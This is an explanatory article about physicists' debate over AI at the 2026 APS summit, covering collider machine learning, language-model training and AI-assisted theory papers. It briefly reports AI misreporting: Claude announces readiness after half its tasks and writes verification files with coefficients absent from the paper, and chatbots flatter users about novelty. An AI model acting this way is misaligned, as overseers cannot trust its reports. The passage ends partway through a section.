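# The dispute over AI and the future of physics at the 2026 American Physical Society summit

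## The Denver summit and the kinds of AI physicists use

In March 2026, at the American Physical Society's Global Physics Summit in Denver, physicists disagreed in public about what AI will do to their profession. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University who estimates that working with AI made his research ten times faster, forecast that large language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from text and can write prose, computer code and mathematics. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and remains human work. Chua (2026), in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*, a report for the magazine Physics World, described an audience of early-career physicists who had come for practical advice. The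 timing of Schwartz's forecast also mattered to them, because a physics doctorate in the United States takes about six years. If he is right, a student who began that autumn would graduate after the models had surpassed human intelligence.

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional society of physicists in the United States, runs the summit and publishes the Physical Review journals. The main programme ran from Monday 16 to Friday 20 March, after a Sunday session with the 2025 Nobel laureates. A preview, *14,000 Physicists Descend on Denver for the Global Physics Summit* (2026), predicted nearly 14,000 attendees, in person and online. APS's archive of the meeting (2026) lists 12,233 presentations in 1,303 sessions. An attendee writing in Physics World's *Many-body effects at the world’s largest physics conference* had to choose among more than 80 simultaneous sessions, some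 of which were series of ten-minute talks.

The dispute was about language models, but the session on AI and careers, one of the summit's 1,303 sessions, also covered other kinds of AI. The two speakers before Schwartz, Malachi Schram of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Hilary Egan of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, talked about AI for specialised tasks such as detecting equipment failure, which physicists have used for decades.

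### Machine learning on measurements

Machine learning means programs that learn patterns from data. According to *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026), an essay on how AI enters the branches of physics, particle physicists were already using neural networks to recognise patterns in the 1990s. They had little choice, because their experiments produce so much data. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, detectors register up to thirty million proton collisions a second. Custom electronics keep about one in four thousand, and software then filters those, but nearly everything that remains is still background.

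A search for a rare decay of the Higgs boson shows how the sifting works. The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012, decays too quickly for any detector to see it, so they look for the particles it decays into. About one in 5,000 Higgs bosons decays into two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, but many other processes also produce pairs of muons. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two muons to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. Pairs from Higgs bosons cluster near 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass), while the number of pairs from other processes varies smoothly between 110 and 160 GeV, with no peak near 125.

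The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Evidence for the dimuon decay of the Higgs boson in pp collisions*, looked for that cluster in LHC data from 2022 to 2024. The data contained about 475,000 muon pairs between 120 and 130 GeV. Using a fit, the collaboration attributed about 1,600 of them, or one in 300, to the Higgs boson.

Before looking at the mass, the physicists sorted the collisions, mostly with a method called boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a collision, such as whether the muon pair's sideways momentum was above a certain value. A training program picks the questions that best separate simulated Higgs decays from simulated background. The physicists know which is which because they generated both. A single tree separates them badly, so boosting adds many more, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and combines their outputs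 into one score.

ATLAS used these scores to divide its collisions into 23 categories. The fit gave about 4 Higgs decays against a background of about 10 in the purest category, and 170 against 136,510 in the most diluted. A background of B events fluctuates by about √B, so S/√B is a rough measure of how clearly a signal of S events stands out. For the unsorted sample, that ratio is about 2.3. Sorting raises it to about 3.6, calculated as the square root of the sum of the 23 categories' squared ratios.

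The full fit, which must also estimate the background from the data, gave an excess of 2.8 standard deviations, which rose to 3.4 when the physicists added older data. According to the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS closes in on rare Higgs decays* (2025), background alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3,000 tries. Particle physicists call that "evidence" and reserve "discovery" for five standard deviations.

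Boosted decision trees were already routine by then. The textbook chapter *Boosted decision trees* (2022) traces their first uses in the field to the MiniBooNE and D0 experiments, and the review *Supervised deep learning in high energy phenomenology* (2019) credits them with a part in the Higgs discovery. They are also easy to audit. The program produces one number in answer to one question and cannot propose another. Physicists can measure how often that number is misleading by running the program on simulated collisions whose origin they know.

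Each of these programs does one job, and an LHC experiment runs a long chain of them. On 15 October 2026 CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a single "Large Physics Model" that would cover the whole chain. It would train on billions of simulated collisions, then reconstruct real ones, identify particles and flag unexpected signals. This would be a foundation model. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) sets three conditions for that term: the model first trains on a large body of data to build a general internal representation, physicists then adapt that representation to other tasks, and the adapted model outperforms one trained from scratch.

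CERN calls the project, FLARE, the first foundation model for collider physics, but *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe, 2026) lists existing ones, such as OmniLearn, that handle jets, the narrow sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. FLARE would also begin with jets and take in entire collisions only in a second phase. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's AI work, compares its complexity to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and concedes that "maybe it doesn't work". Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) notes that the partners gave no timeline or budget. FLARE was still a plan at the end of November 2026.

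### Language models and agents

FLARE would resemble a language model in size and perhaps in design. ATLAS already uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to identify certain jets. But FLARE would have different inputs and outputs. A language model takes in text, code and equations and produces more of them, so it can attempt almost any task that a physicist does at a desk.

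Its training has roughly three steps. In the first, a program feeds the network text in pieces (words or parts of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that came next, so the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then slightly changes the network's billions of adjustable numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. A network that learns to predict physics papers well also learns a good deal of physics.

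In the second step, the developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and then adjust the model toward the preferred ones.

The third step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. (The adjustment to human preferences often uses reinforcement learning too.) The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics. A program scores each attempt by its final answer, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to break a problem into parts, try another approach when the first fails, and test a result before giving it.

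None of these steps rewards truth directly, which is the main reason language models can state false things fluently. The first rewards likely text, and a wrong formula in the right style is likely text, especially when the case differs from the usual one. In *vibe physics*, his account of a long calculation with Anthropic's model Claude, Schwartz complains that Claude kept going back to textbook conventions after he had made it write down different ones. Training on human preferences can reward agreement. Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, said in APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) that chatbots flatter their users about how novel an idea is. Scoring only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere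 in the paper. A boosted decision tree also makes errors, but physicists know its error rate in advance, which they don't for a language model's new derivation.

Correct answers also need careful interpretation, because a model trained on much of the internet may have memorised a published solution, as Kagan-Kans (2026) points out in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A fair test therefore needs problems that have never appeared online.

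An AI agent is a language model with access to a computer. The model writes a command, the computer runs it and adds the output to the text the model is working from, and the model writes the next command. This loop lets an agent run simulations, keep notes in files and fix code that crashes, though code that runs without crashing can still calculate the wrong thing.

Physicists at the summit mostly described modest uses. Four of the attendees APS News interviewed regularly used language models to help with code. One of them, Abhijit Chakraborty of Virginia Tech, said that a coding task of four or five hours could shrink to a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. By November, language models were also contributing to the methods of particle physics. Wehlen (2026) reported in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* that algorithms proposed by language models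 had made certain calculations for particle collisions more efficient.

### The stages of a research project

How much a tool like this changes physics depends on which part of the work it does. A physics project passes through six stages, usually with some returning to earlier ones, and different people do different stages.

| Stage | In theory | In a large experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The supervisor chooses for a beginner; experienced researchers choose their own | The collaboration sets a programme years ahead; small groups pick single analyses |
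| Choosing a method | The supervisor or a senior co-author decides which approximations to trust | Physicists and engineers design the apparatus; the analysis group decides how to select data |
| Calculating or measuring | Students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate) do most of it | Technicians and shift crews run the machine; students and postdocs analyse the data |
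| Checking | The student checks first, then the supervisor and co-authors | The analysis group checks, then other groups in the collaboration |
| Writing | The student often drafts and the supervisor revises | A small team drafts and the whole collaboration comments |
| Review | A journal editor asks outside physicists, the referees, to judge the paper | The same, after an internal review |

Most physicists post a paper as a preprint before the last stage, so colleagues often read a result before any referee has.

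The first stage depends on what physicists call taste, a researcher's judgement about which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. The fourth stage takes more time than outsiders expect. A theorist will test a new formula in a limiting case where the answer is already known, or compare it with a simulation, and a mismatch can send the project back to the second stage.

Sarah Demers of Yale University, who chairs the APS Panel on Public Affairs, gave a similar list at the summit's town hall on AI: physicists come up with hypotheses, run experiments, confirm the results, estimate the uncertainties and share their findings. "None of this changes with the adoption of AI," she said, as APS News reported. That is hard to dispute as a description of what physics requires, but it leaves open whether people or AI will carry out each step.

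Theory and experiment differ most at the third stage. A theorist works with equations and can complete a whole project on paper and a computer, often with one or two coauthors. A language model can therefore take part in every stage. An experimenter has to build something and wait for results. Smidt mentions detectors that hold thousands of tons of liquid argon, and researchers who get only a few hours at a shared X-ray source. She writes that no single physicist does everything from design to theory. An agent can analyse the data from such an instrument, but people still have to do physical work such as aligning the mirrors.

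Theoretical physics also differs from pure mathematics. Almost no real problem has an exact solution, so theorists must decide which details to ignore, and a computer program can't verify that choice the way it can verify a proof.

Schwartz uses the order in which students learn these stages as a scale for AI. He describes theory students at Harvard; other departments keep different timetables, and experimental students spend much of their time learning an apparatus. His students typically just take classes in their first year. In their second, they get a well-defined problem, with a goal precise enough that somebody can check the answer. The problem often extends an earlier study with an established method, and the supervisor can spot and correct the student's mistakes. Calling an AI model "second-year-student level" means that it can do this kind of project with this kind of supervision.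 The supervisor has already done the first stage and most of the second, and is ready to do much of the fourth.

The problems are open-ended from the third year on. Students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes find that the original question was the wrong one.

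## August 2025 to February 2026: the first theory papers made with language models

Schwartz dates the models' mastery of graduate coursework to August 2025. By then, he wrote, GPT-5 could do the work for "basically any course we offer at Harvard", which puts it at the end of the first year on his scale. OpenAI had released the model on 7 August, and some early users found it lacklustre, according to *GPT-5 for AI-assisted discovery*. Schwartz was relying on his judgement as a teacher, not on a test result, but the date is plausible because the training text includes so many solved textbook problems.

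Results in research were more uneven. Scott Aaronson, who works on the theory of quantum computing, wrote in September 2025 that he had asked GPT-5 for help with a problem in a proof. After five minutes, the model gave a confident, plausible answer that was wrong (quoted in Willison, 2025). Aaronson explained the mistake, and the answers improved over a few more rounds. He thought the model could get an expert unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper correctly.

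Alex Lupsasca, a theorist at Vanderbilt University, was more impressed. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how he got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars and gave it to ChatGPT. The model solved it in 11 minutes, using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematical journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo. In August he tried a newer model on black-hole symmetries he had derived himself, and it completed the calculation in under half an hour. That was a weaker test, since he had published the result in June, but it convinced him. In October he became the first hire of OpenAI's new science programme.

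### Hsu's test for nonlinear quantum mechanics

Late in 2025 Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University announced what he thought was the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI. *Physics Letters B* had accepted it after peer review. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) examines whether physicists can modify a basic feature of quantum mechanics without contradicting relativity.

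Schrödinger's equation is linear. In it, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes, and the Hamiltonian does not depend on that state. As a result, the sum of two solutions is also a solution, which is why a particle can be in a superposition of two places. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored Hamiltonians that do depend on the state.

Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they slice spacetime into moments differently. A relativistic theory's predictions must not depend on the slicing. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation describes how the quantum state changes when a theorist pushes a slice forward slightly at a single point. If no light signal can pass between points x and y, pushing the slice at x and then at y must give the same state as pushing it at y and then at x. In ordinary quantum field theory, this holds if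 the Hamiltonian densities at the two points commute, meaning that the order in which they act doesn't matter.

Hsu's paper adds a state-dependent term N to the Hamiltonian density H. The condition then becomes

[H(x) + N_x, H(y) + N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0

where the square bracket is the difference between the two orders of acting. The other terms are there because N depends on the state. A push at y changes the state, which can change N at the distant point x, and δ_y N_x is the size of that change.

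GPT-5 suggested using this condition. Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he was testing models on his own 2014 paper because he could easily judge their output. By his account, GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly, and as he pursued the subject it proposed the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach and produced the new paper's core equations. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu had given the model a sizeable hint by telling it to look at the state of the whole field. Kajuri still thought the idea was neat and would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with it.

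Hsu had one model generate each step and another verify it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. He described all this in a companion article but disclosed less in the physics paper, whose acknowledgements mention using AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work".

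Hsu applied the condition to three nonlinear theories. The two that failed have an extra term at x that depends on the average values of fields elsewhere. One of these was a 2021 proposal by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who had designed it so that no influence could travel faster than light. Kajuri thought its failure might be the paper's most important result. The third theory, of Weinberg's type, has an extra term that depends only on the average at x itself. It passed if operators at distant points commute, but Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution would stop them from commuting, so this theory would fail too.

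Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first objected that the question was old. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on his blog superposer, he wrote that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows faster-than-light signals. On 7 December he updated the post with the more serious objection that the condition tests for the wrong property.

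Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, uses two entangled particles to explain the problem, one held by Alice and one by Bob. Their spins are opposite, but neither has a definite direction of its own. Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian contains a term proportional to his particle's average spin. That average is zero, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's must point down, its average spin becomes −1, and the term switches on. Her measurement has changed his Hamiltonian instantly, at any distance, even though her operator and his spin operator commute. Hsu's condition contains neither entanglement nor measurement, so it can't detect this.

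The test detects whether a theory is local, meaning that the Hamiltonian at each point involves only that point. Oppenheim showed this by applying it to linear theories.

| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear theory that couples distant points directly | Yes | No | No |
| Weinberg's type | No | Yes | Yes, if distant operators commute |
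| Nonlinear theory with averages from distant points | No | No | No |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's | No | No | No |

Hsu had argued that distant operators would stop commuting in nonlinear quantum mechanics. In February 2026, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest showed in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* that they still commute. Once the state is given, the evolution acts on operators as an ordinary unitary transformation, which preserves their commutation relations, so Hsu's central claim is incorrect. Diósi also noted that semiclassical gravity, in which quantum matter produces a classical gravitational field, is a nonlinear theory of this kind and would be impossible if Hsu were right.

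The two critics differ on where the conflict with relativity arises. Oppenheim holds that Weinberg's theory violates relativity and that the condition fails to detect it. Diósi holds that the equation itself respects relativity and that the conflict arises when one adds the collapse of the state during a measurement. On either view, the condition can't rule the theory out. By November 2026 specialists were treating the matter as settled. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, cite both replies as a rebuttal before applying the condition to their own nonlinear theory.

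Hsu answered in the comments under the blog posts. He told Oppenheim that proposals for state-dependent quantum mechanics keep appearing, that impossibility proofs are notoriously hard to obtain in physics, and that the failure of Kaplan and Rajendran's theory might mean the new conditions were "more powerful than you think". This is a fair reply to the complaint that the question was old, but it doesn't address the point about locality. Kajuri raised a separate problem. In the 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan found that evolution between arbitrary slices generally has no consistent unitary form in more than two spacetime dimensions. Hsu replied that their result concerns evolution over a large distance, while his condition concerns infinitesimal steps. Kajuri was less critical than Oppenheim, and thought the condition might still be useful for excluding theories like Kaplan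 and Rajendran's if its starting point is valid.

The case also showed a weakness in having models check each other. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper, and none of them found the error until he pointed it out. (He used Claude himself to polish his rebuttal and simulate a round of peer review.) A second model may well catch a mistake in the algebra, but finding this error required asking whether the condition measured what the paper said it measured. Hsu and the journal's referees missed it too. Hsu had warned that non-experts using AI at the frontier would produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output", and the example is more worrying because he is an expert.

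Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of the field, was the most pessimistic. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit (2025) argued that fundamental theory already had strong pressures to produce worthless papers and no mechanism for recognising them, and he feared "a tsunami of slop". One paper isn't enough evidence for that, and the rise in submissions came later. One of his readers hoped instead that journals might finally stop publishing formulaic papers if machines could produce them at will.

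### The gluon amplitude

OpenAI announced a more successful collaboration on 13 February 2026. Lupsasca had invited Andrew Strominger of Harvard, his former supervisor, to visit the company in January and bring a hard problem. Strominger picked one that he and his collaborators had been unable to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. They had tried it on ChatGPT the previous spring, but it "just fumbled," he told the Harvard Gazette.

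The problem concerned a scattering amplitude, a complex number that theorists calculate for a given set of particles entering a collision and a given set leaving it. The square of its magnitude gives the probability of that outcome. The usual method is to add up Feynman diagrams, each of which depicts one way the process could happen. Tree diagrams, the ones without closed loops, give the leading approximation. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, yet the sum is sometimes remarkably short. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a formula with a single term for any number of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, when two of them have negative helicity and the rest positive. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.)

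The textbook answer is zero when only one gluon is negative. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) retrace the argument for this and find a gap. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which must be paired with either another polarisation vector or a momentum to calculate a diagram's value. Theorists have some freedom in choosing these vectors and can make the product of any two zero, so each vector must be paired with a momentum. The points where lines meet in a tree diagram supply at most n − 2 momenta, which leaves at least two vectors unpaired, so the amplitude is zero.

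The gap is in the clever choice. The momentum of a massless particle splits into two halves. For any two particles i and j, the first halves give a bracket ⟨ij⟩ and the second halves give a bracket [ij]. The choice requires dividing by the brackets ⟨1a⟩ between the negative gluon and each of the others, so the argument fails if those are zero. Guevara and his co-authors use the term "half-collinear" for the case where every ⟨ij⟩ is zero but the [ij] are nonzero. This can't happen for real particles, because in ordinary spacetime both kinds of bracket vanish together. It can happen for complex momenta, or in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

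No experiment at the LHC will therefore see this amplitude. Theorists care about it because of self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the gluon theory. This simplified theory has a rich set of classical solutions, and its tree amplitudes ought to contain the same information, but it was hard to see how they could if nearly all of them were zero. The old result remains correct outside the special case. A later review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), still derives the zero in general and cites the half-collinear amplitudes as a recent addition.

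Strominger, Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study and David Skinner of Cambridge had suspected before any model was involved that the amplitude could be nonzero. Guevara had found an expression for it, but it was extremely complicated. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the physicists worked out the cases of up to six gluons by hand. The six-gluon expression already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these results for the case where one incoming gluon decays into all the others, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any n.

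That formula is a product of n − 2 factors. Write s(i,j) for the sign, +1 or −1, of the bracket [ij]. For four gluons, after removing some standard prefactors, the amplitude is

½[s(1,2) + s(2,3)] × ½[s(3,4) + s(4,1)].

Each factor is 1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the amplitude can only be 1, −1 or 0. The formula for n gluons follows the same pattern, with one factor for each gluon m from 2 to n − 1. Each factor is half the sum of two signs, one from comparing gluon m with gluon m + 1 and the other from comparing gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. For six gluons, four factors replace the 32 terms.

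The formula fit four cases but was still a guess. An internal OpenAI model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for n gluons from the amplitudes for fewer gluons. In the decay case, almost every term in the recursion contains a factor of zero, and only one term remains. Rewriting that term's step functions as signs gives the formula.

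The physicists spent a week going through the solution and writing the paper. They checked by hand that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that is equivalent to summing all the diagrams. They also tested it against properties that any such amplitude must have. Under Weinberg's soft theorem, for example, the amplitude must become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times a known factor as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. None of these properties is obvious from the formula, so a wrong guess would probably have lacked at least one of them.

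The gluon result held up and Hsu's didn't because the physicists had an exact procedure for checking the answer before the model made its guess. In *What does generative AI mean for science?*, published in the Morning Star, Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett worried that outsiders have to trust the gluon paper's authors, one of whom, Kevin Weil, is an OpenAI executive with a product to promote. His interest is a good reason to be careful with the publicity, but any specialist can check the formula by putting it into the recursion.

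Lupsasca, by then an OpenAI employee himself, gave the model too much credit when he called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "that is done by an AI". People chose the question, suspected the answer wasn't zero and worked out the cases from which the model generalised. The model did the step at which they had stalled, and Strominger didn't know how long they would have been stuck there. "Maybe we'd have never gotten it," he said. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whom OpenAI quoted in its announcement, had been curious about these amplitudes for about fifteen years. He said he had long felt that computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and that this example was especially well suited to AI. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also called the result genuinely new. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) leaves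 open how far the method generalises.

It generalised at least to gravity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, published the corresponding result for gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, in March. The general expression is again unwieldy, with 44 terms for five gravitons. In a suitable decay region it shrinks to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43].

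Here the brackets themselves appear, so the amplitude varies with the momenta, where the gluon one only jumps between three values.

The graviton paper also gives a reason for the simplicity. Half a century ago Roger Penrose solved the classical version of self-dual gravity, a simplified theory of gravity, and an infinite-dimensional symmetry generates his solutions. Guevara and his co-authors show that the same symmetry generates the amplitudes. It relates the amplitude for n gravitons to the one for n − 1, so they could start from three gravitons and build up the rest. The argument assumes something about how smoothly the amplitude behaves, and they don't know whether it works outside the decay region. They confirmed the formula separately with a recursion that is equivalent to summing the diagrams. They write that GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal model "played a significant role at all stages".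 This credits the AI more broadly than the gluon paper does, but doesn't attribute any particular step to it.

Schwartz, who had posted his own calculation with Claude in January, thought all these projects still needed physicists to point the models in the right direction. He wrote that the models "have no clue what an interesting problem is yet".

### The meeting in Princeton

The Institute for Advanced Study, where Guevara and Arkani-Hamed work, was discussing the same tools that winter. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, attended a closed meeting there about AI and later described it publicly. The most widely repeated part of his account was a remark that AI could already do about 90% of the intellectual work. This is one participant's recollection of a private discussion. Schwartz mentions an "emergency meeting about using LLMs" soon after he visited the Institute in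 January, which was probably the same event, but he doesn't report what anyone said there.

Even if Kipping's recollection is exact, the 90% is an impression, and it could refer to a share of the tasks or of the hours. The distinction matters a lot in the gluon project. The model made the guess and found the proof, which could be counted as most of the intellectual work, but the physicists had already spent most of a year on the problem and needed another week afterwards to be sure of the answer.

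## December 2025: the calculation behind the tenfold claim

Schwartz's tenfold claim comes from a project in the last two weeks of December 2025, when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. He kept a detailed record, and Anthropic published his account and some of the model's working files. The company benefits from his conclusion, but he is frank about the model's failures, and anyone can compare a draft from December with the paper he posted in January.

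He chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year student. It extended his own earlier work, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself. He reasoned that if a model couldn't manage that, it certainly couldn't manage the open-ended problems students take on in later years.

### A distribution with an edge at 3/4

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can annihilate into a quark and an antiquark that fly off in opposite directions. Neither can exist on its own, so each turns into a jet of ordinary particles. Sometimes one of them first radiates an energetic gluon, which makes a third jet. A stronger force makes this happen more often, so physicists use the shape of the debris to measure the force's strength. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000, recorded millions of these collisions.

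The C-parameter reduces that shape to one number. To define it, Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, takes the momentum **p** of every particle and builds a 3 × 3 matrix with the entries

Θ_ij = (Σ p_i p_j / |**p**|) / Σ |**p**|

where both sums run over all the particles, and i and j stand for the directions x, y and z. With axes chosen to suit the debris, only the three diagonal entries remain. These are the eigenvalues λ1, λ2 and λ3. They add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is shared among the three axes. The C-parameter is

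C = 3(λ1λ2 + λ2λ3 + λ3λ1).

| Shape of the debris | Eigenvalues | C |
|---|---|---|
| Two particles back to back | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Three equal particles 120° apart | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4 |
| Particles spread evenly in all directions | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |

The three equal particles can each be given a momentum of 1, pointing along (0, 1), (√3/2, −1/2) and (−√3/2, −1/2) in a plane. The squares of the first components add up to 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and those of the second to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2. The mixed products sum to 0. Dividing by the total momentum of 3 gives two eigenvalues of 1/2, and the third is 0 because all the momenta lie in the plane. So C = 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

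No other arrangement of three particles has a larger C. Their momenta must add up to zero, so they lie in a plane, which makes λ3 = 0 and C = 3λ1λ2. Since λ1 and λ2 add up to 1, their product is at most 1/4, and C is at most 3/4. The same limit applies to any number of particles in a plane. A larger C requires at least four particles that don't all lie in the same plane.

Theorists can't solve QCD exactly for such a collision, so they expand the answer in powers of the coupling αs, which is about 0.118 at the energy where LEP took most of its data. The leading term for C describes three partons (quarks or gluons), so it is zero above 3/4. The predicted distribution drops abruptly at that maximum instead of tapering off. Collisions with C within a small distance ε of the maximum can differ from the symmetric arrangement by about √ε in two independent ways, so they fill an area proportional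 to ε. The number of collisions per unit of C therefore stays finite and nonzero up to 3/4.

The next term adds a fourth parton, which should fill in the region above the cliff. Instead it gives a prediction that goes to infinity at the edge. Gluons that have very little energy, or that travel nearly parallel to the parton that emitted them, are extremely common in QCD. Normally their large positive contribution cancels against a large negative one from gluons that the partons emit and reabsorb. But reabsorbed gluons leave only three partons in the debris, and three partons can't get above 3/4, so the cancellation fails there. Writing c for (8/3)(C − 3/4), the worst part of the new term, as a multiple of the cliff's height, is

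(αs/2π) × [(17/3) ln²c + (47/6) ln c].

This "correction" is already 1.6 times the height of the cliff at C = 0.7538, and four times at C = 0.7504. Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber analysed this behaviour in 1997 and named it a Sudakov shoulder.

The repair, called resummation, adds up the largest terms from every order of the expansion. They form an exponential, and the prediction above the edge becomes the height of the cliff times 1 − R(c), plus a smooth remainder. In a simplified version, R is e raised to minus the correction given earlier. At C = 0.7538, R = e^−1.6, or about 0.2, so the first part of the prediction is 80% of the cliff's height instead of 160%. Closer to the edge, it approaches 100%, so a slope replaces the cliff and the spike.

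A real calculation must also include the second-largest terms and allow for αs changing with energy. Theorists organise this with soft-collinear effective theory, which splits the process into factors. A hard function describes the production of the three partons, three jet functions describe how each parton becomes a jet, and a soft function describes the low-energy gluons that the partons emit together. If the collision energy is Q, the natural energies of the hard, jet and soft functions are Q, Q√c and Qc. The large logarithms come from the ratios of these energies, so theorists calculate each function at its own energy and then use known equations to bring them all to a common energy. The formula that combines the functions is a factorisation theorem, and everything later in such a paper depends on it.

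Arindam Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Xiaoyuan Zhang had done this for two other measures of shape in *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (2022). The C-parameter was a natural next case but not an urgent one, because collisions that spread out this much are rare and LEP's data near the edge are sparse. For heavy jet mass, by contrast, the shoulder reaches into the range that physicists use to measure αs.

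### Text prompts only

Schwartz first asked each of the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. The paper had to include a derivation of the factorisation theorem, comparisons with earlier results, checks against simulation and a final plot with uncertainty bands.

He then set strict rules for a supervised attempt. He would give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only text prompts, and would not edit any file himself or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had also obtained them through text prompts. He wanted to find out whether any sequence of instructions like those a supervisor might give a talented student could lead a model to produce a good physics paper.

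The work began with a plan. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed one, Schwartz had the models merge the best ideas, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages:

1. the kinematics, meaning which shapes are possible
2. the structure of the next-to-leading term
3. the factorisation theorem
4. the anomalous dimensions, which determine how each function changes with energy
5. the resummation
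6. the matching of the resummed formula to the ordinary expansion
7. the documentation.

Claude saved the result of each task in a separate file and wrote a summary of each stage. Before starting a task, it reread the earlier summaries. Schwartz knew that language models lose track of long conversations, and he found that they work much better when they can look things up. The first files were literature reviews. Anthropic's *Task 1.1* is Claude's summary of the 2022 paper, including the points that mattered for the extension, and Anthropic's *Task 1.2* covers the paper by Catani and Webber.

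Claude got through the seven stages in about two and a half hours, leaving most of the numerical work for later. Even this part needed supervision. Claude reported that it was ready for the second stage after completing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. It crashed and lost its context during the second stage, and later tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and wait for him to look at the summary.

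Claude did the numerical work quickly. It compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates electron–positron collisions, wrote scripts to analyse the output, and compared the simulated distribution with the formulas. It made elementary normalisation mistakes, such as with factors of 2 and the width of histogram bins, but the curves matched after a few tries.

Writing the paper took more prompting. The first text looked like notes, and Claude kept leaving out results it had already obtained. Before each new section, Schwartz made it go through the task files one by one, which often revealed formulas in the paper that differed from those in the notes. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page first draft with equations, plots and references.

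### What was wrong with the draft

By 22 December the draft of *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (Schwartz, 2025) had grown to about 70 pages and looked professional. Schwartz listed Claude Opus 4.5 as his co-author, then read the draft closely.

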